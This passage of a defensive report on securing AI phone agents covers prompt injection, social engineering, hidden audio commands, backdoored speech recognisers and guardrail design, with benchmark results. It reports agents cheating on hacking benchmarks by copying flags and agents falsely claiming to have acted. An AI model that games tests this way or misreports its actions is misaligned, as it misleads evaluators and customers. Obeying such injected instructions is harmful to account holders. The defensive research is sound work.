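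*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared old challenges with ones from competitions still in progress, which had no public solutions. Three models, all from 2025 or earlier, solved 14.4 per cent of the old challenges and 6.3 per cent of the live ones. The live challenges may have been harder, although the competitions had broadly similar difficulty ratings. When the researchers told two of the models to ignore anything they remembered about a challenge, their success rate on the old set fell from 13.6 to 9.7 per cent, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

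Looking up answers during the test was easier to prove. Lee and colleagues gave one agent web search, and its score on the old challenges rose from 12.6 to 24.1 per cent. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag itself. In one case it installed a software package that contained the answers to the whole benchmark.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found less copying with newer models. It examined the traces behind 1,056 recovered flags. The agent had carried out an attack in 72.9 per cent of cases, and in another 10.9 per cent it had worked out the flag by reasoning that human reviewers could verify. Most of the rest were flags that the challenge had left exposed, and only 17 came from memory or an outside source.

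That is more reassuring about memorised flags than about memorised methods. If a model follows a memorised walkthrough, the trace shows a real attack, and Milner and colleagues would count it as one. But the model would have no memorised walkthrough to follow on a client's system.

Developers can reduce the problem by using challenges published after the model's training data ended and checking every web search by hand, as *AutoPentest* (2025) did. *Capture the Flags* (2026) presents a tool that rewrites a challenge's code while keeping the same exploit. If an agent solves the original but fails the rewritten version, it was probably relying on familiar details, though an agent that solves both may still be remembering the method. A testing firm can avoid most of this problem by planting its own flaws and never publishing them, as long as the AI supplier doesn't train on the firm's test sessions.

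### What only a known target can count

Defenders of practice targets can reply that counting the flaws a tester missed requires a target whose flaws are all known. A report to a client lists only the flaws the team found, so a short list could mean either a secure system or a poor test. In the benchmark by Dahiya and colleagues, even the best approach missed 35 flaws, which they could count only because they had the full list.

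Two teams can estimate how many flaws they missed on a client's system if they test it independently. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. But this assumes all flaws are equally easy to find. If both teams found the obvious flaws and missed the subtle ones, the true total would be higher. Only a practice target with known flaws allows an actual count of missed flaws, and that count leaves out any flaws the target's makers don't know about.

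The reply makes a good case for using practice targets to measure testers, but it doesn't show that the measurements predict performance in engagements. A tester who misses a simple planted flaw will probably miss similar ones at a client, but one who finds nine out of ten planted flaws may still find a much smaller share of the flaws in a client's system, which can include kinds that nobody thought to plant.

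Much of the original objection applies to how people use targets rather than to targets in general. Only the person marking the exercise has to know where the flaws are. An instructor can put unpublished flaws in a realistic application and sometimes hand out a hardened build instead, so that trainees have to decide when to stop looking. Making the flaws representative is harder. The best source is probably a firm's own past engagements. With its clients' permission, the firm can recreate flaws that its testers found in the clients' systems, along with some that its first team missed and a later test caught.

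## Which protections belong in code rather than in the model's instructions?

Most repairs to the practice targets, such as taking the customer's ID from the login session, move a decision out of the model. They follow the rule that a model shouldn't authorise any action a caller can manipulate it into taking. The model can still identify what the caller wants and request it, but ordinary software decides whether that caller may have it.

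The rule covers any decision where a mistake would let somebody see or change something they have no right to. Riley's tone, the order of its questions and its advice on when to cancel a card can stay in the system prompt, because a mistake there usually leads to nothing worse than a poor call.

### What happened when agents lost sight of the records

The most direct test of this rule on voice agents is *Aegis* (February 2026). Its AI caller attacked the simulated bank, IT support desk and logistics firm, which ran on seven audio models from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family. The caller had five goals and five personas. It tried each goal ten times in each persona, with at most ten exchanges per attempt.

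The researchers also varied how the agent reached customer data. With direct access, it could read the raw records. With query-only access, it could send questions to an intermediate layer of software and see only the results, not the records. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among the seven models.

| Attacker's goal | Direct access | Query-only access | Effect of the change |
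|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass (getting past the identity check) | 9.2–18.0% | 0% | Fell to zero for all seven |
| Privacy leakage | 13.6–27.8% | 0% | Fell to zero for all seven |
| Privilege escalation (gaining powers the caller shouldn't have) | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% | Fell for all seven |
| Data poisoning (getting the agent to accept false information) | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% | Rose for five |
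| Resource abuse | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% | Rose for three |

The two zeros occurred because an agent with query-only access had no record to read out. An agent with direct access could itself compare the caller's answers with the record, so a persuasive caller could presumably get it to accept a wrong answer or read out the right one.

Privilege escalation persisted because the change limited what the agent could read but not what it could do. For every goal except authentication bypass, the AI caller had a real customer's login details. In the bank, it could then ask for a higher credit limit, and the function that handled those requests could approve them automatically. *Aegis* concludes that access restrictions alone can't deal with such attacks. That is true of restrictions on reading, but if a separate credit system had made the decision, the model couldn't have granted the increase.

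The other two rows are less worrying than they look. Success rates for data poisoning rose by 1.2 to 3.6 percentage points, or at most two extra successes in 50 attempts, which could easily be chance. "Resource abuse" mostly meant off-topic chat, so an agent failed if it told a joke or helped with homework. A cap on call length limits how much money this wastes.

Three human callers tried the same goals as the synthetic caller against agents with direct access. They bypassed authentication more often than the synthetic caller did on all seven models, by about four percentage points on average, but results on the other goals were mixed. Three people are too few to represent attackers in general, and they didn't test the query-only agents.

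*Aegis* has other weaknesses. Its models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and a language model judged success from transcripts alone. With 50 attempts, every success rate should be a multiple of 2 per cent, but many of the published rates, such as 10.4 per cent, are not, so the researchers may have averaged several runs. The text also gives a maximum of 20.8 per cent for authentication bypass, which matches a side experiment with a different attacking model. If a zero rests on 50 attempts, the true rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, so the zeros are believable mainly because the design explains them.

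### What stricter instructions achieve

A developer could write a firmer system prompt without changing the agent's access. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on personal agents, which handle a user's messages, payments and files. In its benchmark, an AI attacker poses as a relative, colleague or company in a text chat and works up to a request for money or passwords. Half of the 320 tasks are in Chinese and half are in English. On the Chinese tasks, attacks succeeded against all 11 models, at rates from 16.9 to 84.3 per cent.

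The researchers then gave two of the models a safety prompt:

| Model and language | Attack success | With safety prompt | False claims of action | With safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Chinese | 18.1% | 0.6% | 64 | 52 |
| GPT-5.4, English | 43.1% | 16.3% | 35 | 17 |
| GLM-5, Chinese | 61.8% | 36.9% | 187 | 221 |
| GLM-5, English | 53.7% | 35.0% | 130 | 131 |

The safety prompt clearly helped against attacks without prompt injections, where GPT-5.4 failed on only one of 160 tasks (0.6 per cent). But when the attacker's messages also contained prompt injections, GPT-5.4 with the same safety prompt failed on 45.0 per cent of the Chinese tasks and 70.6 per cent of the English ones, barely better than the 72.5 per cent for English without the safety prompt. GPT-5.4 also refused 45 per cent of legitimate requests without the safety prompt and 55 per cent with it.

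The false claims are statements such as "I have already called the police" from an agent that has used no tool. He and colleagues argue that prompt-level defences teach a model to sound safe, but their evidence is mixed. The number of false claims rose for GLM-5 in Chinese but hardly changed in English, and it fell for GPT-5.4 in both languages. For the small model Qwen3-8B, it nearly doubled, from 120 to 238, with an automatically optimised safety prompt that cut attack success only from 84.3 to 73.8 per cent.

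These were text agents acting for a user, so the rates don't apply to a bank's phone line, but false claims would matter there too. A customer who hears that a stolen card is frozen will stop worrying. Instructions can't guarantee that the statement is true, but software can block the words "your card is frozen" until the card system confirms the freeze.

### Identity that the model cannot change

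*Rogue Agents*, an article by Twilio, which sells telephone and messaging software, recommends treating a language model as an untrusted client, as developers already treat a web browser. For example, an online shop accepts only a truck's item number from the customer's browser and looks up the price itself at checkout, so the browser can't set the price.

In Twilio's product for building assistants, the developer's application sends the user's identity to the assistant with a message. When the model calls a tool, Twilio's software adds that identity to the request as a header, a labelled field separate from the values the model chose. It also adds a session number and a signature showing that the request came from Twilio. The model doesn't write any of these fields, so a prompt injection can't alter them. If the user asks for a text message, the tool can look up the phone number on file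 for that identity and ignore any number the model supplies.

The simulated bank in *Aegis* used a weaker arrangement. Its login function gave the model a session token (a temporary password for the call), which the model included in each later request. An attacker would struggle to guess the token but might persuade the model to read it aloud.

Passing identity outside the model helps only after something has established who the user is. On a website, the login does this. The phone agent in *Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services* (2026) compares the calling number with the bank's records, then requires a PIN before it activates or deactivates a card. The PIN is the real protection, and the agent checks it with a tool. A bank could go further by accepting the PIN only from the keypad and sending the digits straight to the checking program, so that the model never handles them.

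Recognising a speaker's voice isn't enough to authorise a request either. Xu and colleagues distinguish evidence about who spoke from permission to give a particular instruction. A bank might correctly recognise the voice of a customer's adult son, but he still has no right to cancel her card.

*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate of this kind on Rory, an agent that answers billing calls for an electricity company. Rory's verification rules are in its tools, whereas Riley's were in its written instructions. The tools don't open an account until the caller's account number, name and one further detail match. After that, they use the verified account and ignore any account number from the model. A failed check returns only the number of attempts left, not which detail was wrong, and three failures lock the check.

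Across fourteen voice systems, the agents respected the gate on 99.0 per cent of graded calls but made the right account changes on only 54.8 per cent. The first figure slightly overstates their performance, because an agent that never verifies anybody can pass by doing nothing. The simulated callers were ordinary customers, some of them angry, and none was trying to break in. The gate seems to work in everyday use, but nobody has yet published results from testing it against attackers.

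### Checking every tool call

A verified caller may still ask for something they aren't allowed to do, so before a tool runs, a separate program should check the action, the thing it affects and the values the model supplied. When Riley asks to replace a card, the program can check that the card belongs to the verified customer, that it is still active, and that no replacement is already in the post.

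A list of permitted tools isn't enough, because an attacker can change a value passed to a permitted tool, such as the recipient of a payment. *ToolFence* (2026) presents a system that catches this. A model turns the user's request into a policy that sets out the permitted tools, the sources for each value, and budgets, and a rule-based program checks every proposed call against that policy. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, the system cut attack success for the model Qwen3-max from 21.2 per cent to zero and lowered success on ordinary tasks by 2.0 points. Its weak point is that a model writes the policy, and a second model can extend it when a legitimate step is missing.

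Checks written in code vary widely in how many harmful actions they block. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested four increasingly strict checking programs on 33 variants of harmful tool calls, some of which added an extra recipient to a list or disguised a file path. A plain list of allowed tools let through 27 of the 33. Simple checks on the values passed to the tools let through 18, and more careful ones let through 6. The strictest program, which permitted only the actions and targets that the current task needed, let through one. A developer who writes "we validate the inputs" in a security questionnaire could mean any of these.

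The researchers also tested the strictest program with two small models, using 156 attacks on each. The smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64 per cent of attacks and the larger one in 84 per cent, but the program allowed the call in only 1.3 and 7.7 per cent of attacks, respectively. A warning in the prompt reduced how often the smaller model obeyed the attacker from 67 to 65 per cent, and the larger one from 86 to 55 per cent.

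One of their results counts against the rule. When they marked untrusted text and added a detector, the larger model obeyed none of the attacks, compared with 7.7 per cent with the checking program. But the attacks were fixed in advance. An attacker who can keep rewording a message has more to gain from retrying against a detector than against a rule in code that prevents customers from accessing each other's cards.

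Code also can't check everything. Even the strictest program lets an agent write a false report if writing reports is part of its job. Code could stop Riley from ordering a card for a stranger, but not from giving a customer the wrong delivery date.

### Smaller powers

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its job requires. Twilio's example is a database login that can read certain tables but can't change anything. Twilio also advises developers to send the model only the data it needs for the task, which protects against leaks the same way query-only access does in *Aegis*.

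Narrow tools, such as one that can only freeze a card, are also easier to check because their effects are predictable. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes another rule-based system for checking tool calls. In one benchmark, 60 per cent of attacks led to calls that the agent had no authority to make, a kind of mistake that rules catch well. But 13 per cent of the calls the system stopped involved tools whose effects it couldn't predict, such as general operating system commands, so it had to block them whether or not they were harmful.

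### Confirmation through a second channel

An impostor who has bought a customer's details will pass an identity check that relies on them. The bank can stop many such callers by asking for confirmation outside the call, for example in the customer's banking app. The software should write the confirmation message directly from the pending action. If the model writes it, an attacker could get the customer to approve something different from what the message describes.

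Asking a person to confirm an action can also fail. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that reviewing an action by voice can be much harder than on a screen. For example, a caller asked "Shall I go ahead?" may not have taken in the last four digits of the card.

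An attacker may also block or control the second channel. In *SEA*, attack success rose sharply on tasks where the agent couldn't reach the user's family to check a story, although the attacker in those tasks also knew more about the victim. In the hardest tasks, an accomplice answered and confirmed the lie. A bank should therefore send confirmations only to an app or number it registered before the call, and refuse the action if no answer comes.

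Some companies have an employee approve risky actions instead. If the employee catches 90 per cent of bad requests, an attacker who submits ten independent ones has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Aljumaily and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with an assumed reviewer. When human approval was the only defence, a fully compromised model carried out a severe action in more than 90 per cent of episodes. They suggest capping approval requests at a fixed number per session, after which the software automatically refuses any more.

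### Limits on amount and rate

Spending limits have to apply to totals. In one of the *SEA* scenarios, the attacker poses as the user's mother and asks for $50, $100, $80, $500, $300 and $500, each with its own excuse. A limit of $500 per payment would allow all six, for a total of $1,530. A daily limit of $200 would stop the third. *SEA* found that agents judged each request separately. Keeping a running total in code avoids this mistake.

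The same applies to guesses. If a bank uses a four-digit PIN and allows three tries per call, an attacker who calls 100 times gets 300 guesses and a 3 per cent chance of hitting a random PIN. Locking the account after three failures across all calls cuts this to 0.03 per cent. But the attacker could still try three PINs on each of 10,000 accounts and expect to get into about three of them. The bank therefore needs to count failures across the whole phone line as well as for each account.

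### Design patterns and what they cost

These checks limit what a manipulated model can do. Developers can also structure the agent so that hostile text is less likely to manipulate the part that acts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | Cost in usefulness |
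|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list | The agent can't handle requests nobody foresaw |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Alter the contents of a planned call | The agent can't change course after reading the data |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Skew the answer about the attacker's own document | The task has to divide into independent pieces |
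| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model returns | The planner can't react to what the text says |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, and software runs it | Alter the data that the program handles | The program has to anticipate every step |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's words before the model writes its final reply | Influence the first step | The reply may miss details that the user gave |

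For a phone agent, the patterns differ most importantly in whose text they guard against. The middle four patterns mainly protect an honest user from hostile documents. If the caller is the attacker, a model that plans first will plan what the attacker asks for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the action selector and context minimisation for their customer-service chatbot, and say the system should also keep the agent from accessing other customers' data during a session.

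Both patterns probably reduce an assistant's usefulness more on the phone than in text. Callers change their minds, correct themselves and say things like "no, the other one", which a model can't interpret without the earlier conversation. A bank might use an action selector for freezing and replacing cards, and a less restricted model with no access to accounts for general questions.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is the best-known code-then-execute system. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model reads untrusted text but can't use tools. The software that runs the program labels every value with its source and permitted readers (*CaMeLoT*, 2026), and a policy uses those labels to allow or deny each tool call. If a calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to email a stranger, the instruction can't add a step to the program, and a policy can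 stop private data from going to the wrong address.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL, without extra policies, in teams of agents that pass work to each other, using a version of AgentDojo. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. The remaining attacks succeeded when one agent copied hostile text into its instructions to another, which mistook the text for a trusted request. When the researchers sent such text through a separate channel, no attack succeeded.

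The average of 12.9 per cent comes almost entirely from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1 per cent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6 per cent). Even without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 only 1.5 per cent of the time and never against GPT-5.5, so a company that uses a recent model could reasonably ask whether it still needs CaMeL. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks don't adapt, and that adaptive attackers have broken every leading model in large tests.

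On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing any data. CaMeL's original evaluation found a smaller drop on AgentDojo. According to Aljumaily and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77 per cent of tasks there, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent.

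CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers little protection against a hostile caller. It would be a better fit for a bank employee's assistant that reads incoming email than for Riley.

### Redesigning a bank's phone agent

Suppose Riley's bank starts with a poor design. Once the caller gives the last four digits of a card, a tool puts the whole customer record into the prompt, including the address, recent transactions and staff notes. In the system prompt, the bank tells Riley to check the caller's answers before helping. Riley can freeze, cancel or replace any card, post a replacement to any address, and raise credit limits. The bank could make seven changes to this design.

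| Change | Attack it removes | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A separate program checks the caller's answers and returns only pass or fail | Talking Riley into reading out the address, or into saying which answer was wrong | Pass with stolen details |
| The phone system stores the verified customer's ID, and every account tool uses it | Passing as oneself and then acting on a stranger's card, or forging a lookup result | Misuse an account after passing as its owner |
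| Small tools replace the full record, and staff notes stay out of the prompt | Instructions hidden in the notes, and leaks of the whole record | Learn what the small tools return |
| The credit system decides on limits, and new cards go only to the address on file | Talking Riley into a higher limit or a different address | Have a card posted to the real address and steal it there |
| The customer confirms cancellations and replacements in the banking app | Ordering a card with stolen details alone | Trick the customer into confirming, or take over the app |
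| The bank counts failed checks per account and across the phone line | Guessing over hundreds of calls | Lock a customer out on purpose |
| Software announces an action only after the card system confirms it | None, but it stops false reports that a card is frozen | Get Riley to say other untrue things |

The first two changes should take priority because they are small pieces of ordinary programming and block the attacks that need only a persuasive caller. The last is worth having even if nobody attacks. In the tests of Rory, the simulated callers believed that 2,072 calls had achieved their goal, but 1,122 of those (54 per cent) failed at least one of the benchmark's checks. Meyer and colleagues point out that a caller hears the agent's assurance but can't see what it did.

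Some of the changes inconvenience honest customers. Riley can no longer answer "what did your colleague promise me yesterday?", because the answer is in the staff notes, so that call goes to a clerk. Somebody whose bag has been stolen may have lost the phone with the banking app on it, so the table doesn't require app confirmation for freezing a card. The bank can undo a malicious freeze in a minute, while a delayed freeze could cost the customer money. Cancelling and replacing a card still require confirmation because they can wait.

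Locking an account after three failures also lets a spiteful caller shut a customer out, so the lock should block only phone verification and leave the app and branches working. If Riley transfers locked-out callers to a clerk, the clerk needs the same pass-or-fail check. Otherwise an attacker could reach someone who can see the whole record just by failing three times.

The bank can test the new design by replacing the model with a script that always makes the worst request. With the original design, the script could disclose the entire customer database during the call and send cards to any address. With the new one, it could still freeze the caller's own card without asking, quote the wrong delivery date, chat about football or hang up. The bank has to rely on the system prompt to limit these failures, with some help from filters on Riley's speech and from staff who review the logs.

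## What can filters, audio defences and monitoring stop?

Access checks in code keep a manipulated Riley from reaching strangers' cards, but they can't stop it from saying something false or acting on words its customer never spoke. Guardrails, which are filters or rules that check a model's inputs or outputs, can catch some of these failures. How well they work depends heavily on where in the call they run and how fast they are.

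### Four places for a guardrail

| Position | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's audio | Second voices, background sounds, some cloned voices | Whether the speaker has a right to what they ask for |
| Transcript | Suspicious wording, in one turn or over the whole call | Tone, who spoke, and anything the recogniser left out |
| Tool call | The exact action and the values the model supplied | Anything Riley only says |
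| Reply | Account data, false claims and abuse | Actions Riley has already taken |

Kang, Fang and Li (2026) give examples in *AudioGuard* of risks that a transcript doesn't capture, such as a cloned celebrity voice or a scream in the background. Their guardrail checks the sound and the transcript separately, then combines the results according to the service's rules. It was about 15 per cent more accurate than Gemini 3 acting as a judge and took about half the time. Their tests used the content rules of podcast, conferencing and chat platforms, so they provide little evidence about fraud at a bank.

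A check on written replies can also miss how the words will sound. *Ottilie* (2026) describes an AI livestream shopping host that read viewers' messages aloud. On its first night, viewers sent strings that meant nothing in writing but were profane when spoken. *Ottilie* recommends filtering everything the host might say, including its stock phrases and viewers' names.

A filter on the caller's words is even weaker with a speech-to-speech model, whose transcript may come from a separate recogniser. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, the guide to its voice toolkit, calls the transcript a "rough guide" and warns that it can arrive after the reply has begun. OpenAI says the toolkit's ready-made guardrails check only the agent's replies, but developers can switch off automatic replies and check the caller's transcript first. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes software that does this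 on every turn. The software still passes the audio to the model unchanged, so an instruction that the recogniser missed can get through.

### How long can a check take?

The gap between speakers in human conversation is typically about 200 milliseconds, according to *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support. *HEART* allows a voice agent 750 to 1,000 milliseconds without guardrails: 150 to 300 for detecting the end of a turn and recognising the speech, about 500 for the language model to begin its answer, and 100 to 200 for the first sound. *AVTR-1* (2026), which presents software for talking avatars, budgets 1,090 milliseconds for the voice agent.

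Some agents take longer just to decide that the caller has finished. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) tested this on Turkish speech and found that an agent with a fixed silence timer had to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to avoid interrupting the speaker at more than 10 per cent of pauses.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) summarises older research on computer use, which suggests that people can keep their flow of thought through a delay of about one second, but that a delay of about four seconds can disrupt a dialogue. A voice agent therefore has time for a check that takes a tenth of a second, but hardly for an additional model that takes three seconds. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production filter with a target of completing 90% of checks within 100 milliseconds, excluding network delays.

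Developers can hide some of the delay by checking a reply in pieces. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for three arrangements, where a reply has *N* tokens in *M* pieces, the model generates *v* tokens a second, and each check takes *D* seconds:

| When the check runs | Total time |
|---|---|
| Once, after the whole reply | *N*/*v* + *D* |
| After each piece, while generation waits | *N*/*v* + *MD* |
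| Alongside generation of the next piece | *N*/*v* + (*M* − 1) × max(0, *D* − *N*/(*Mv*)) + *D* |

In its tests, the average reply had 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing generation for every check would add 576 milliseconds per reply, but running the checks during generation would add only 36 milliseconds, provided the model produced no more than about 278 tokens a second.

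On the phone, the delay before the first word matters more than the total delay. At 80 tokens a second, a caller would wait about two seconds if Riley checked the whole reply before speaking, but only 0.16 seconds if it checked and released the first piece. Riley could check later pieces while the caller listened to earlier ones. But a filter that checks each piece separately can miss a leak spread over several.

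*Predict, Don't React* (2026) notes that a check that doesn't hold text back can block risky text only if it keeps pace with generation. OpenAI's toolkit runs its check every 100 characters while the agent is speaking, and again on the finished text. Because a model usually generates text faster than a voice can read it, the check can often cut the agent off in time. Missing an occasional rude remark is acceptable, but nobody can take back a customer's address once the caller has heard it, so Riley should hold any sentence that might contain account data until the check finishes.

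The bank also has to decide what happens if the guardrail stalls. *Ottilie*'s developers found that a missing time limit could have silenced their host indefinitely, so they added a 45-second limit, which would be far too long for a phone call. If the guardrail hasn't answered after a second, Riley could reasonably give a branch's opening hours, but it shouldn't order a card.

### VoiceSHIELD-Small, a detector that listens

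Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, present a free detector that judges the sound directly. It builds on Whisper-small, OpenAI's open speech recogniser. Whisper's encoder turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, *e*₁ to *e*ₜ, each describing a short stretch of sound. The detector averages them:

*h* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₜ) / *t*

A small neural network then converts *h* into a probability that the speech is malicious, while Whisper's unchanged decoder produces the transcript. Averaging is quick and emphasises features that persist through the recording, but it dilutes brief ones, so a short instruction in the middle of a long, ordinary request may be harder to detect.

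On a mid-range graphics card, the detector takes 90 to 120 milliseconds and runs while Whisper is transcribing. Ranjan and colleagues estimate that a text filter would take 50 to 100 milliseconds, but it could start only once the transcript was ready.

Ranjan and colleagues had voice actors record 6,310 clips in English, averaging eight seconds, and set aside 947 for the final test. The detector missed 7 of the 300 malicious clips (2.3 per cent) and wrongly flagged one of the 647 safe ones (0.15 per cent), so it was 99.2 per cent accurate overall. The researchers say these results come from their default threshold of 0.2, but their comparison of thresholds lists them under 0.5.

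The test was much easier than detecting attacks on a bank's phone line. The safe clips included requests for the weather, a timer or a joke, while the malicious ones included demands for passwords and claims to be an administrator. On Riley's line, an honest customer and an impostor may both ask which address the bank has on file, in the same words. The clips were also studio quality, and nobody tested the detector on telephone audio. Four of the seven missed attacks had heavy background noise, and the one false alarm involved a non-native accent and two people talking at once, all of which are common on real calls.

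Nearly a third of the test clips were malicious, which is also unrealistic. If the true share were one utterance in 10,000 and the error rates stayed the same, the detector would catch nearly all ten malicious utterances in 100,000 but raise about 155 false alarms, so only 6 per cent of its alarms would be real. If Riley hung up at every alarm, and each call had ten utterances, about 1.5 per cent of honest callers would be cut off. The bank could instead respond to an alarm by requiring confirmation in the banking app.

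### What defences cost ordinary users

False alarms are the most visible drawback of a defence, but research on Lakera's game Gandalf found another. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analysed 279,675 prompts from players trying to make a model reveal a password. The researchers randomly assigned players to different models and application types, and varied the order of the defences. They then sent the same defended models 1,000 ordinary harmless prompts and 60 harmless prompts written to look suspicious.

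Defensive system prompts made the answers shorter and changed their content, even when the model didn't refuse anything. The longer, stricter prompt had the larger effect. Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, particularly on the phone. But a bank that counts only blocked calls wouldn't notice if Riley had stopped telling customers how long a new card takes to arrive.

Pfister and colleagues suggest choosing the defence with the highest value of

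*V* = (1 − λ)*Q* + λ*R*

where *Q* can be the share of attackers who fail, *R* the share of ordinary users who finish without a block, and λ, between 0 and 1, the weight the developer puts on those users. A defence that blocks everybody has a perfect *Q* and an *R* of zero. Riley's bank might choose a high λ for general questions and a low one for replacing cards. It should measure *R* on its own customers' calls, because the results for most of the defences in the study changed a lot between the ordinary and the suspicious-looking prompts.

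Combining defences helped. When the researchers replayed attacks against a word filter, a second model acting as a checker, and the strict system prompt, all three blocked the same attack only 14.5 per cent of the time. Of the players who reached the level that combined all three, 2.9 to 6.4 per cent beat it, depending on the application. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, so the success rates are out of date.

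Ending a session after three flagged messages stopped 75 per cent of the attacks that had got past every individual filter, because those attackers had set off the filters earlier in the session. A caller who is cut off can redial, so a bank would have to keep the count across calls. The rule would also shut out some honest customers who sound suspicious. Attackers have defeated many published filters by adapting to them.

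### Instructions hidden in sound

An attacker near an honest customer, or a recording playing in the room, can add instructions to the sound that reaches the agent. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 models in a simulated environment, with instructions that overlapped the user's speech. Some of the instructions were hard for human listeners to notice or understand. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 27 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite completed only 42 per cent of ordinary requests with no attack, so it may have resisted mainly because it wasn't good at following instructions.

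Riley's identity check offers no protection here, because the real customer has already passed it and the hidden instruction acts with that customer's authority.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker alters a recording that the user later gives to an assistant. The altered recording still sounds natural. The attack succeeded 79 to 96 per cent of the time, on average, across 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour. To prepare it, the attacker needs a copy of the model or a closely related one. On three commercial agents from Microsoft and Mistral, the altered recordings triggered unauthorised tool use 41 to 65 per cent of the time. This is a bigger concern for an agent that processes voicemail than for Riley's live calls.

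A transcript filter can miss both attacks. Warnings in the prompt help little, lowering the success rate by less than 7 percentage points in most of the tests by Chen and colleagues. Asking the model to review its own answer caught only 28 per cent of attacks. Inspecting which parts of the input the model attended to caught 93 per cent, but only 69 per cent when the attacker knew about the check. A bank that rents its model usually can't see the internals this check needs.

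Liu and colleagues' defence instead separates the voices in the audio and blocks the request if a second voice seems to belong to a different person and is saying something meaningful. It cut the success rate of one type of attack from 71 to 2 per cent, but of another only from 82 to 34 per cent. The false alarm rate was 1.5 per cent or less with traffic or park noise, but rose to 14 per cent in a cafeteria and 35 per cent in a meeting room where several people were talking. A customer's television could also cause false alarms.

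Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent ask the user to confirm doubtful requests. The hidden audio might also answer a spoken question, so the bank should use its app to confirm a request for a replacement card.

### A speech recogniser that adds words

A tampered speech-recognition model can insert a request into the transcript with no extra sound in the room. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) altered models so that they transcribed most people normally but changed the transcript for one chosen speaker. The attacker must tamper with the model before the operator installs it, and then only has to wait for that person to talk. Zorz notes that the companies at risk are those that use someone else's speech model exactly as supplied.

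In a simulated bank, a tampered version of Whisper added a request for a $5,000 transfer to the transcripts of 93 per cent of the target's recordings (97 per cent according to the abstract) and 1.7 per cent of other people's. Four AI agents given transcripts containing the request made the transfer in 48 to 82 per cent of cases. Multiplying the two rates for the agent that made the transfer most often gives a transfer for about 77 per cent of the target's recordings. A transcript filter could process the added request, but nothing would indicate that the customer hadn't made it.

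The attack is less reliable than those figures suggest. In a simpler test, in which the model replaced everything the target said with a fixed phrase, it worked 90 per cent of the time for the main target and 50 to 68 per cent for four others. With telephone-quality sound, the 90 per cent fell to 53, and results varied enormously between training runs. The attack also nearly doubled Whisper's error rate on one standard test of ordinary speech but barely changed it on another, so routine accuracy tests might reveal the tampering.

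The best protection is to know where the model came from. An operator can download it from the original publisher, compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the published one, and keep a record of everyone who has retrained it. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody changed the file after publication, but not that the publisher's own training was clean. Retraining the tampered Whisper on clean recordings reduced the attack's success rate to 2.3 per cent or less, even when the recordings did not include the target's voice. Retraining was less reliable for the audio model Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, and one set of clean recordings lowered the rate only from about 46 to 32 per cent.

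An operator can also run a sample of calls through another supplier's recogniser and look for requests that appear in only one transcript. Customers should confirm the amount and recipient of a transfer in the app before any money moves. This confirmation works whichever part of the voice system the attacker has corrupted.

### Calls meant to run up the bill

Some callers only want to keep Riley on the line. In Traffic Light Protocol's *AI Voice Agent Security*, a 2025 podcast, two security practitioners describe attackers who play recordings to keep a voice agent talking, or connect one company's agent to another's so that both companies pay for the call. The practitioners estimate that an attacker can get ten internet phone lines for about US$5 a month, and SIP, the protocol that sets up the calls, doesn't verify the number a caller displays.

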